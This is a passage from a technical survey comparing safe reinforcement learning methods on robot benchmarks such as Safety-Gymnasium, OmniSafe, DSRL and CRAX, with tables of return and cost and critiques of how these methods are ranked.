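| None | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
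| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Failsafe replacement | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

Krasowski and colleagues concluded that replacement performed best on average over all five algorithms. The learning algorithm seems to matter at least as much as the filter, since in their table masking was the best filter with TD3 and the worst with continuous PPO. Many of the differences are also small compared with the standard deviations, which reached 0.16.

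The unfiltered continuous PPO and TD3 policies had violation rates of about 95 per cent in the test episodes, so they are a weak baseline for reward. Unfiltered discrete PPO had no violations after training and earned the highest reward in its column. In that case, the filters helped by making training safer, since all the unfiltered algorithms had violations during training.

Masking was at a disadvantage with continuous actions because it needed a simple description of the safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues approximated the safe actions with a box centred in the space of all actions, but such a box can exclude many safe actions. With discrete actions, the program can check each one separately.

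Projection moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe options at the next step. Small numerical errors can then make the filter's problem unsolvable, so the filter needs a backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues recommended projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

They also tested whether the learning algorithm should record the action it proposed or the action the robot carried out after a correction, and whether it should subtract a penalty for needing the correction. Recording the proposed action with a small constant penalty worked best on average. With discrete PPO and projection, the penalty cut the share of corrected steps from 46 to 2 per cent, and the reward improved from −0.34 to −0.24.

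Recording the executed action harmed PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy. When continuous PPO with random replacement learned from executed actions, the filter had to correct 86 per cent of steps in the test episodes, compared with 23 per cent when PPO learned from its own proposals. The policy trained on executed actions therefore relied on the filter's corrections to stay safe.

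### Why shields are missing from the main rankings

None of the five algorithms in the 2019 Safety Gym comparison used a shield. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended that benchmark and tested the 16 algorithms in the SafePO library. Its overview of the library describes Lagrangian and projection-based methods for one or several agents, but no shields. The projection-based methods project the whole policy during an update, as in PCPO, and do not check individual actions. The best-known rankings therefore don't show how shields compare with Lagrangian methods.

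The most likely reason is that shields need information the benchmarks do not provide. A barrier function for the Point robot would need the positions of the hazards and a model of how the robot moves. For Doggo, the model would also need to include foot contacts. Krasowski and colleagues say that Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability analysis, a general method of calculating a safe set, is infeasible beyond four state variables. The method they used for their own benchmark scales better, but converting its result into the form their filters needed took too much computation for larger systems.

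A designer could take the missing information from the simulator, but a comparison with PPO-Lagrangian would then largely measure the value of that information, as with GP-MPC and PPO in safe-control-gym. The learned safety layer would make the comparison fairer because it needs only data. That data would have to include a quantity that changes gradually, such as the distance to the nearest hazard, which the designer would have to derive from the lidar readings.

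Shields also solve a different problem, because they enforce a hard constraint that forbids even the occasional shortcut allowed by the usual cost limit of 25. A well-made shield should have a cost rate close to zero but would probably earn a lower return than a method trained to meet that limit. Neither method would then rank above the other under Safety Gym's ranking rule.

Researchers have tried to reduce the need for an exact model. Krasowski and colleagues describe a filter by Fulton and Platzer that uses several candidate models and stays safe if at least one of them is always correct. Another filter, by Wabersich and Zeilinger, learns the robot's motion with a Gaussian process, but it cannot give a hard guarantee because what it learns is uncertain. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites work by Waga and colleagues on shields for black-box environments,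 whose inner workings the designer does not know. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield needs at least an approximate model when the safe actions depend on the state, because otherwise it cannot tell which actions to block.

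## Safety-Gymnasium in 2023: tasks, algorithms and scores

A group at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium in 2023, and it has largely replaced Safety Gym. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes it as the benchmark that most current research on safe reinforcement learning uses. Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's 2019 tasks and adds many others, and its paper includes the broadest comparison of constrained methods up to that time.

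### Why Safety Gym needed rebuilding

Safety Gym controlled the MuJoCo simulator through a Python package called mujoco-py. According to Ji and colleagues, mujoco-py received no updates or support after 2021 and worked only with certain versions of a compiler. Safety Gym also required an old release of the NumPy library that conflicted with newer software. Safety-Gymnasium calls MuJoCo directly, installs with a single command and renders images about twice as fast on an ordinary processor.

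Ji and colleagues also found faults in Safety Gym's environments. One of the lidar modes could not detect low objects. By default, the cost of a step was either 0 or 1, so a light touch on a vase could score the same as a hard collision, and one violation the same as several at once. They argued that this binary cost discarded information an algorithm could learn from.

Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost as a separate value, whereas Safety Gym put it in the field for extra information. In the code example in Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, each step returns six values: the observation, the reward, the cost, two flags for the end of the episode, and the extra information. The standard Gymnasium interface returns only the other five, so a program written for it stops with an error until someone changes it to accept the cost as well.

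### New robots and tasks

Ji and colleagues kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots, and adjusted Point and Car to shake less. They added Racecar, which steers its front wheels and sets its speed like a real car, and Ant, a four-legged robot with eight controls.

| Task | What the robot does | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Runs or swims forwards as fast as it can | Exceeding a speed limit |
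| Circle | Moves around a circle | Crossing a wall that cuts off part of the circle |
| Vision-only | Drives on a race track or works on a building site, guided by camera images | Hitting barriers, entering forbidden areas and similar events |
| Multi-agent velocity | Runs or swims while separate policies control parts of its body | Exceeding a speed limit |
| Dexterous hands | Throws a ball from one hand to the other | Moving forefinger joints outside a narrow range |

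The Circle task resembles one from the original CPO experiments. If the robot is at position (x, y) with velocity v, and d is the radius of the circle, the reward and cost are:

**reward = v·(−y, x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − d|)**

**cost = 1 if |x| > x_lim, and 0 otherwise.**

The numerator is the robot's speed around the centre multiplied by its distance from the centre, and the denominator grows as the robot strays from the circle. Without constraints, the best path is the full circle, but part of that circle lies beyond the walls at x_lim. A safe robot has to follow the walls there, which earns a lower reward.

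In the multi-agent tasks, the policies share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. In one version of Ant, two policies control four joints each. The hand tasks run on Isaac Gym, which simulates many copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor. A policy for the simplest hand task receives 398 numbers at each step and controls 40 joints. One joint of the forefinger can move 20 degrees to either side, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step when the joint is more than 10 degrees from the centre.

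### Sixteen algorithms in 54 environments

SafePO has 16 algorithms, ten of them constrained. The study used 54 environments: 40 navigation tasks (five robots, four tasks and two levels), six single-agent velocity tasks and eight multi-agent velocity tasks. It left out the vision-only tasks and the hand tasks. Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 throughout and took the scores from ten evaluation rounds over several random seeds. They reported scores for 13 of the algorithms, leaving out three unconstrained ones.

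In the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag) reduced cost by 98 per cent and return by 45 per cent compared with unconstrained PPO. Some of the loss in return is unavoidable, because the robots earn reward for speed and the constraint limits speed. With Ant, for example, PPO had a return of 5,900 and a cost of 944, while PPO-Lag had a return of 3,222 and a cost of 5.

These results for legged robots are much better than those from 2019, when Lagrangian methods could hardly get Doggo to move. But a speed limit is an easy constraint to learn, because the robot's own movement determines whether it breaks the limit, and a robot that runs slightly too fast can slow down a little and keep most of its reward.

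PPO-Lag did less well at navigation. Across the 20 level 1 tasks, it cut total cost by about 89 per cent but kept only 36 per cent of PPO's return on average. It kept about 81 per cent in the five Circle tasks but only about 20 per cent in the other 15. It finished over the cost limit in 15 of the 40 navigation tasks, compared with one of the six velocity tasks. Ji and colleagues attributed the difference between the two groups to randomness, since the obstacles in a navigation task are in new places in every episode.

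PPO is a weak baseline for some of these percentages. On PointCircle2, PPO had a return of 54.39 without a constraint, while TRPO-Lagrangian (TRPO-Lag) had a return of 82.62 and a cost of 6.63. A constraint cannot raise the best possible return, so PPO must have been far from the best policy. On PointPush1, RCPO, the Lagrangian method of Tessler and colleagues, had more than five times PPO's return.

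### A claim that the scores only partly support

Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit in the velocity tasks, but their detailed results contain several exceptions. TRPO-Lag had a cost of 59.85 on Humanoid, more than twice the limit, and slightly exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah with 25.23. On Swimmer, PPO-Lag had a cost of 27.68 and FOCOPS had 32.62.

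These are four of the 48 results for single agents. With several agents, five of the 16 results for constrained methods exceed the limit, including a cost of 59.73 for the multi-agent version of PPO-Lag on Swimmer. The claim does hold if "average" means the average over tasks. TRPO-Lag's mean cost over the six single-agent tasks is 24.4, because low costs on Ant and Hopper offset a high cost on Humanoid. However, a CMDP sets a limit for each task, so staying within the limit on Ant does not compensate for a Humanoid robot that speeds for 60 steps per episode.

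### CarGoal1 and the choice of limit

In CarGoal1, the Car robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. CarGoal2 is the harder version, and the table gives scores for both. CPPO-PID, the method of Stooke and colleagues, uses PID control to adjust the multiplier.

| Method | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 cost | CarGoal2 return | CarGoal2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.57 | 58.91 | 31.59 | 215.74 |
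| TRPO-Lag | 27.49 | 27.28 | 3.27 | 47.18 |
| CPO | 26.23 | 40.71 | 3.55 | 32.63 |
| PCPO | 20.64 | 35.41 | 1.83 | 57.82 |
| RCPO | 18.49 | 21.45 | 2.61 | 25.45 |
| FOCOPS | 17.58 | 23.22 | 3.28 | 23.01 |
| PPO-Lag | 14.57 | 9.84 | 0.59 | 16.81 |
| CUP | 6.38 | 15.67 | 2.45 | 125.80 |
| CPPO-PID | 1.00 | 61.71 | 0.12 | 23.09 |

Four methods stay within the limit of 25 on CarGoal1, and RCPO has the highest return of the four. TRPO-Lag's return is 49 per cent higher than RCPO's, but it exceeds the limit by about two unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so it ranks below all four, including CUP with its return of 6.38. TRPO-Lag would easily rank first if the limit were 28, while PPO-Lag would rank first at a limit of 20, with little more than half of TRPO-Lag's return. The methods would have behaved differently if trained with another limit, but the example shows how much a ranking can depend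 on a small difference in cost.

That difference is also smaller than the noise in the scores. *PIGDreamer* (2025), a paper on a newer method, quotes another set of SafePO results for CarGoal1, also with a limit of 25, and gives a margin of variation for each score.

| Method | Return / cost in the 2023 paper | Return / cost as quoted in *PIGDreamer* |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 27.49 / 27.28 | 22.2 ± 3.9 / 26.2 ± 6.1 |
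| CPO | 26.23 / 40.71 | 23.2 ± 1.9 / 28.2 ± 4.6 |
| FOCOPS | 17.58 / 23.22 | 21.5 / 28.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 14.57 / 9.84 | 13.8 ± 3.3 / 23.4 ± 10.8 |

FOCOPS is under the limit in one set and over it in the other, and PPO-Lag's cost more than doubles between the two. TRPO-Lag's margin of 6.1 is almost three times the amount by which it exceeded the limit in 2023. The ranking by return is more stable, with TRPO-Lag and CPO well ahead of PPO-Lag in both sets. The scores can therefore distinguish methods that behave very differently, but they are too noisy to show which of two methods near the limit is safer.

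### Little progress at level 2

PPO's return is almost the same on CarGoal2 as on CarGoal1, so the goals are no harder to reach for a robot that ignores the cost. All eight constrained methods have returns below 4, and only three meet the cost limit. CUP does badly on both return and cost.

The added difficulty at level 2 probably comes mostly from its ten vases. A robot that bumps into a vase can push it into its own path, whereas hazards stay where they are. The hazards also cover a smaller share of the floor at level 2, where the square is larger. They take up about 11 per cent at level 1 and 8 per cent at level 2, based on the dimensions that *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives for the Point version of the task.

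Results are even worse for Doggo. On DoggoGoal2, PPO has a return of 42.04 and a cost of 123.30. The best of the eight constrained methods has a return of 0.28. The other seven have returns below 0.1 and zero cost, which is what a robot would score if it barely moved. Under the 2019 ranking rule, all eight rank above PPO. Results are somewhat better on DoggoGoal1, where CPO has a return of 12.73, about 30 per cent of PPO's, and a cost of 12.40. PPO-Lag has a return of 2.00.

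### PID control in the larger test

Ji and colleagues also sorted the costs during training by how far they were from the limit. PPO-Lag's costs swung widely, with many in the "strongly unsafe" and "strongly safe" groups, while CPO's stayed closer to the limit. With PID control, returns during training were similar to PPO-Lag's, but strongly unsafe results were less frequent. Ji and colleagues concluded that PID control improves safety, and their results agree with the 2020 experiments by Stooke and colleagues.

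The final scores support this only for the velocity tasks. CPPO-PID met the limit in all six and had the highest return of any constrained method on HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer. In the navigation tasks, it finished over the limit at least 23 times out of 40, compared with 15 for PPO-Lag. It also exceeded twice the limit more often than PPO-Lag did. On CarGoal1, its cost was higher than PPO's and its return was only 1.00. One possible reason is that SafePO used the same three gains for every task, although an untrained robot's costs differ greatly between tasks. The sorted results also cover all of training, whereas the scores come from the end.

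### How SafeDreamer plans

None of the constrained methods in the 2023 study learns a model of the environment. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) takes the model-based approach that Ray and colleagues recommended in 2019. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, and several members of the team had also worked on Safety-Gymnasium.

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a neural network, called a world model, to predict the results of actions. The network compresses each camera image into a short code, then uses that code and an action to predict the next code, the reward and the cost. It learns from stored experience, so it can train on the same collision many times.

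In one version, the robot uses the world model to plan each action:

1. The program draws about 500 random sequences of 15 actions.
2. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence. The program scales the predicted cost up to the length of a full episode and counts the sequence as safe if the result is below the limit.
3. If enough sequences are safe, the program selects those with the highest predicted return. If too few are safe, it ignores the return and selects those with the lowest predicted cost.
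4. It draws new sequences similar to the selected ones and repeats the process for six rounds.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again.

Huang and colleagues used a cost limit of 2 instead of 25. The planner scales the cost of a 15-step plan up to an episode of 1,000 steps, so a single unsafe step counts as about 67 unsafe steps and is enough to rule the plan out. A limit of zero would not work, because the model's predictions are never exact. It might predict a cost of 0.001 per step even in a safe place, which adds up to 1 per episode, so the planner would reject every plan.

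A plan of 15 actions can also end just in front of a hazard, so a second version subtracts the predicted long-term cost, weighted by a PID-controlled multiplier, when it compares safe plans. The third version trains a policy inside the world model on imagined sequences of 15 steps, using a Lagrangian method with an extra penalty on violations. This policy chooses actions directly, which is much faster than planning while the robot is moving.

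Unlike a predictive safety filter, SafeDreamer has to learn its model from experience that includes violations, and it offers no guarantee.

### What SafeDreamer scored

The main tests covered five tasks with camera images: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. After two million steps, SafeDreamer's third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that combines a world model with a multiplier, at 94.3 per cent less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the return of DreamerV3, which ignores cost, while keeping its own cost close to zero. Planning earned more reward than the trained policy on PointButton1, where obstacles move. On PointPush1, the trained policy learned to push the box quickly by wedging the robot's head into a gap in it, which the planner had trouble finding.

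Huang and colleagues also tested the third version on other driving tasks.

| Task | Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne, level 1 | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne, level 1 | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |

FormulaOne is a vision-only task in Safety-Gymnasium in which a car must avoid barriers and fences. On this task, SafeDreamer reduced the cost by 99 per cent but lost 21 per cent of the return. Car-Racing is an OpenAI Gym task with an added cost for skidding. SafeDreamer lost less than 2 per cent of its return there, so avoiding skids evidently slows the car very little.

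These are by far the lowest costs among the methods that earn a substantial return, and DreamerV3 is a fair baseline because SafeDreamer builds on it. The comparison with LAMBDA is less certain because LAMBDA was designed for a cost limit of 25, and Huang and colleagues lowered this to 2 while keeping most of the other settings. They also gave the robot a rear camera and changed the form of the sensor data in the tests without images, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the 2023 study.

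The tests used the Point, Car and Racecar robots, which have two controls each, and none of the legged robots from the navigation tasks. Latyshev and colleagues write that methods based on Dreamer struggle when there are many controls. Their method, SPOWL, uses a cautious policy unless a plan has a predicted return at least as high as the policy's and a predicted cost no higher. They set the cost limit at 0.1 and reported almost no violations across a range of robots.

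### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The newest methods have no common ranking because researchers use different cost limits, sensors and amounts of training. PIGDreamer, another world-model method, gives its world model extra information about the state of the environment during training. On CarGoal1, it had a return of 14.5 and a cost of 4.2. Its return was lower than the 18.49 that RCPO earned within the usual limit in 2023, but its cost was a fifth of RCPO's. On PointButton1, it earned 9.6 at a cost of 12.5, while the four SafePO methods in the comparison earned between 4.0 and 8.9.

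The *PIGDreamer* paper says that model-free methods struggle to earn higher rewards even under a looser cost limit. Its own figures for CarGoal1 contradict this, since CPO, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lag all earned rewards above 21. PIGDreamer also exceeded the cost limit of 2 it was trained with on both tasks, so the strict ranking rule counts it as safe only at the looser limit of 25.

Model-free methods have also continued to develop. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, still describe severe oscillation near the cost limit as a weakness of Lagrangian methods. When their program predicts that an action will lead to too much cost, it tries small random changes to the action and trains the policy towards a nearby alternative with a lower predicted cost. Unlike a shield, it doesn't change what the robot does at that moment. Liu and colleagues report fewer violations and smaller swings in cost on several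 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with similar or better returns. *CSPO* reports experiments on nine of the suite's tasks, with baselines that include PPO-Lag from 2019 and CPPO-PID and FOCOPS from 2020.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims that its method satisfies the constraints better than its competitors on Goal and Button tasks with a limit of 25. However, the same passage says that the learned policy frequently violates the constraint in exchange for much higher rewards.

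Researchers have also begun to test shields on the suite. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), even an approximate filter can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, provided it leaves the policy enough freedom. The filtered policies performed as well as or better than constrained methods. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies a learned filter to CarGoal2, using camera images instead of lidar.

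Level 2 remains the harder test. *SB-TRPO* (2025) treats its tasks as problems with hard constraints and compares ten SafePO methods by reward and by the probability that they are safe. A method can earn its best marks only with a positive reward and a safety probability of at least 50 per cent, which is low for a hard constraint. FormulaOne has 200 barriers at both levels 1 and 2, but more of them are around the goals at level 2. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), none of the policies tested completed even one stage of the route at level 2, and those that drove further had higher costs.

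## OmniSafe and the other safe reinforcement learning libraries, 2022 to 2026

Scores in suites such as Safety-Gymnasium depend on the code as well as the algorithm. The equations of PPO-Lagrangian leave many choices to the programmer, such as the size of the network and how often to reuse each batch of data. OmniSafe implements the algorithms in one shared library, so these choices are made once. It has no tasks of its own, so its users train policies in Safety-Gymnasium or in environments they supply.

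### What OmniSafe contains

The Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium described the OmniSafe library in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in September 2024. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that OpenAI had never updated the algorithm code it released in 2019. That code needs TensorFlow 1, a version of the machine learning package that had been obsolete for years.

SafePO, the group's other library, keeps each algorithm in a file of its own. OmniSafe instead divides the work into modules that many algorithms share:

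1. Several copies of the environment run side by side and return observations, rewards and costs.
2. An environment wrapper restarts finished episodes and rescales the observations.
3. An adapter arranges the data in the form that the algorithm needs.
4. The learner updates the policy, along with the networks that predict future reward and cost.
5. An action wrapper converts the policy's output into commands within the robot's permitted range.

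A researcher can therefore change one part and keep the rest. For example, a user can switch from an ordinary CMDP to Sauté RL by replacing the adapter with one that also lets the policy observe its remaining safety budget. Training, filming and evaluating a PPO-Lagrangian policy on PointGoal1 takes six lines of code.

The algorithms form four families: on-policy, off-policy, model-based and offline. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, learn only from the current policy's episodes, while off-policy algorithms also reuse past experience. Offline algorithms learn only from a fixed set of recordings. OpenAI's code for Safety Gym's published results covered only on-policy algorithms.

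OmniSafe can also run several learners at once. Each collects its own data, and they regularly combine their updates so that they all train the same policy.

The 2024 paper contains no scores. Ji and colleagues write that they tested their algorithms on Safety Gym and velocity tasks and that the results agreed with the original papers. The online documentation links to training curves. The examples in OmniSafe's *Features* include curves of episodic reward and cost on PointGoal1 over 10 million steps, and videos of PPO beside PPO-Lagrangian on four navigation tasks. The curves do not show the cost rate, but a reader can estimate it from the cost curve.

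### How fast it runs

OmniSafe's *Efficiency* compares the library with three others on PointGoal1. One of them, RL-Safety-Algorithms, is the library Gronauer (2022) used for his experiments in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. The table gives the average time in seconds per round of 20,000 steps. The small network has two layers of 64 units, and the large one has two layers of 1,024.

| Library | PPO-Lag, small | PPO-Lag, large | CPO, small | CPO, large |
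|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's starter code | 51.6 | 64.0 | 50.7 | 83.1 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 46.3 | 107.5 | 47.2 | 134.1 |
| SafePO | 15.9 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 19.7 |
| OmniSafe | 10.6 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 12.3 |

At these speeds, a PPO-Lagrangian run of 10 million steps with the small network takes about an hour and a half in OmniSafe and just over seven hours in OpenAI's code. The two older libraries do not use a GPU, which matters most for CPO with a large network.

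The comparison with SafePO is weaker evidence of code quality because OmniSafe ran two learners at once, which could by itself explain why it was about one and a half times as fast. All the libraries also made only one pass over each batch of data. Normal training often makes many, so the test mostly measured how quickly each library collects experience.

### One algorithm, several scores

The Safety-Gymnasium paper shows why a common library matters. Ji and colleagues ran CPO and two Lagrangian methods on ten tasks in both SafePO and OpenAI's starter code, and some of them in RL-Safety-Algorithms too. Each cell below gives the return as a share of PPO's, then the cost as a multiple of the limit of 25.

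| Task and algorithm | SafePO | OpenAI's starter code | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid velocity, PPO-Lag | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.07 / 0.09 | not tested |
| Humanoid velocity, TRPO-Lag | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.79 |
| PointButton1, CPO | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.03 / 3.25 |
| PointGoal1, PPO-Lag | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.66 / 0.77 | not tested |
| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lag | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.33 / 0.72 |

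On the Humanoid task, PPO-Lagrangian's return was ten times as high in SafePO as in OpenAI's code. CPO's return was 0.71 in SafePO but only 0.05 in OpenAI's code. All three algorithms did badly in OpenAI's code, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the network or the training settings, rather than how each one handles the constraint.

TRPO-Lagrangian earned almost the same return on Humanoid in RL-Safety-Algorithms as in SafePO, but it stayed within the limit only in RL-Safety-Algorithms. The algorithm alone therefore does not explain its large violation in SafePO.

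CPO exceeded the limit on PointButton1 in all three libraries, but it appears to give up much more reward for safety in SafePO than in OpenAI's code. A reader's idea of this tradeoff would therefore depend heavily on which library's results they saw.

Whether a method counts as safe also depends on the library. In 12 of 30 comparisons between SafePO and OpenAI's code (three algorithms on ten tasks), the algorithm met the limit in one library and exceeded it in the other. Some of these differences, such as 1.01 against 0.79 times the limit, are small enough to be noise, but others are not.

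Ji and colleagues concluded that SafePO performs as well as or better than the other libraries. Their summary score divides average return by average cost, and SafePO scores highest for every algorithm they compared. But the score keeps rising as cost falls below the limit, even though a CMDP only requires cost to stay within the limit. A method with half of PPO's return scores 1.25 if its cost is 0.4 times the limit and 0.625 if its cost is 0.8 times the limit, although both results are equally acceptable. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian was safer and more successful in OpenAI's code than in SafePO.

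### What this does to published rankings

The choice of library can change which method ranks first. In SafePO, TRPO-Lagrangian clearly beats PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, because only TRPO-Lagrangian meets the safety limit. In OpenAI's code, both meet it, and their returns are almost equal.

Scores copied from another library are a particular problem. If a researcher writes a new method in SafePO and compares its return on Humanoid with the 0.07 that PPO-Lagrangian scored in OpenAI's code, the new method could appear ten times better without handling the constraint any better. A ranking is much more informative if one team runs every method in the same library, with the same network and a similar amount of tuning, though it still applies only to that library's implementations of the methods.

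Broad patterns are more reliable. CPO exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks in all three libraries, which agrees with its poor results in 2019.

### Bullet-Safety-Gym: a free simulator

Bullet-Safety-Gym came out in January 2022, when most robot benchmarks still relied on MuJoCo, which had been proprietary software. It uses PyBullet, a free simulator, and combines four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged Ant) with four tasks. The need for a free alternative was already disappearing, because DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced it would release the code. The suite still added a flying robot and a task called Run, in which costs rise within a few updates.

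Gronauer tested four constrained algorithms, searching over their settings and running each combination with four random seeds. TRPO-Lagrangian did best in 10 of the 16 environments. Its weakest results were on Gather, where the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. Both rewards and costs are rare there, and the cost limit of 0.2 allows only one bomb in five episodes.

No single configuration worked for every task. Gronauer had to search a wide range of settings to find ones that met the limit on average, and he warned that results from one configuration can mislead. With TRPO-Lagrangian, updating the multiplier with Adam made the cost swing more than plain gradient steps did. SafePO uses Adam for its multiplier, which may explain some of the differences between libraries.

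Gronauer's results also suggest another reason for CPO's failure in Safety Gym. The 2019 experiments did not reduce the randomness in the robot's actions to zero on a fixed schedule. Gronauer reduced it steadily during training and removed it for the final test, and CPO then met the limit in 13 of 16 environments. His tasks were different, so his results do not rule out the errors in CPO's cost estimates that Achiam identified as a cause.

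Gronauer judged safety only at the end of training because he assumed a robot would learn in simulation first. All of the algorithms violated constraints during training. He concluded that this type of on-policy algorithm may be unsuitable where a constraint must hold at all times. This fits Ray and colleagues' earlier prediction about methods that discard their experience.

### GUARD: more robots and more kinds of danger

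*GUARD* extends Safety Gym with robot arms, a drone, a one-legged hopper and several other bodies. Its new tasks include Chase, in which the robot follows targets that move away, and Defense, in which it keeps intruders out of a circle. It also adds hazards that float in the air and "ghosts", hazards that slowly pursue the robot. Together these make up 72 predefined test environments.

All the algorithms in GUARD build on TRPO and use networks of the same size, so differences in score reflect the safety methods more closely than they would in a comparison across libraries. The target cost is zero, which was hard to reach with CPO, its relatives and the Lagrangian methods.

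GUARD also includes the learned safety layer, which worked well on the drone and a three-jointed arm, where a linear prediction of the cost is fairly accurate, but costs rose sharply on Ant. Lagrangian methods did better on legged robots than on arms. The best method therefore depends on the robot, and not simply on how many joints it has. GUARD's overall assessment of the filters is less clear, because the paper ranks them above the other methods at reducing cost in one passage and last for safety in another.

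Replacing eight fixed hazards with eight moving ones, called ghosts, widened the gap in cost between some of the methods, so a benchmark with static hazards can understate the differences between methods.

### DSRL: learning without exploration

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed exploration from the problem. Their DSRL package contains 38 datasets with more than 75,000 recorded episodes from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. An algorithm must learn a safe policy from these recordings alone, so it cannot cause harm while it learns.

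To gather the data, Liu and colleagues trained Lagrangian methods, CPO, FOCOPS and others under many cost limits and saved their episodes, including unsafe ones. They then thinned out near-duplicates so that the recordings covered a wide range of rewards and costs. The unsafe episodes were harmless because they took place in a simulator. On a physical system, the approach avoids new harm only if suitable records already exist, and Liu and colleagues encourage others to contribute real-world datasets.

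The table gives average results for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Rewards run from about 0 to 1, and costs are multiples of the limit.

| Method | How it learns | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | Imitates every recorded episode | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| BC-Safe | Imitates only the episodes within the limit | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| CDT | Predicts actions from recent steps and a target reward and cost | 0.48 | 1.01 |
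| BCQ-Lag | Estimates the long-run value of actions and adds a multiplier | 0.41 | 2.88 |
| CPQ | Estimates long-run values and penalizes unsafe actions | 0.36 | 3.15 |

BC-Safe, which simply imitates safe episodes, was the only method here to stay within the cost limit on average, but its reward was low. CDT exceeded the limit on 9 of the 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks for which Liu and colleagues give individual results in the main text, although they write that it generally earns more reward while remaining safe. BC-Safe exceeded the limit on two of those tasks. CDT did better in MetaDrive, where its average cost was 0.59 times the limit.

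BCQ-Lag and CPQ, which are both Q-learning algorithms, behaved erratically. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit on CarButton2, yet in MetaDrive it hardly moved, with a cost close to zero and a slightly negative reward. The likely cause is an error in the predicted cost. If the prediction is too low, the penalty has almost no effect, and if it is too high, the policy avoids nearly everything. An algorithm that can explore would discover the error by trying the action, but an offline algorithm cannot try it.

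The standard test uses several cost limits. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives them as 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three random seeds each. Averaging over the limits can hide a failure at the strictest one. For example, costs of 30, 30 and 40 are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5 times their respective limits, and the average of 0.92 counts as safe.

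### CRAX: simulation on a graphics processor

The most important change in the newer suites is speed. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs both simulation and learning on a graphics processor, which can handle thousands of environments at once. Safety-Gymnasium does this only for its hand tasks. On the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium reached at most 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, while CRAX reached 340,000 to about a million, or 25 to 180 times as many. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few environments were running.

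CRAX has eight tasks, some of them from Safety-Gymnasium, each at three levels of difficulty. The new tasks include making a humanoid walk under a low ceiling and making a spider-like robot walk with some of its legs off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and a limit of 25. For the 24 combinations of task and level, the table shows how often each method had the highest return within the limit and how often it met the limit.

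| Method | Highest safe return | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté PPO | 1 | 25% |

P3O applies a penalty when the policy exceeds its cost limit. CRPO needs no multiplier and switches between improving the return and reducing the cost. Neither was consistently best, and PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method but seldom had the highest return. Sauté RL did far worse than in its developers' tests, which used much simpler tasks. On most CRAX tasks, it behaved much like unconstrained PPO.

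Tomilin and colleagues also used the extra speed to test how reliable such rankings are. PPO has a setting, unrelated to safety, that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the return of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O on the Push task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS. The cost of the Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit under most settings, whereas Gronauer had struggled to find settings that met it. His longest runs had 96 million steps, so the methods may have had less time to settle.

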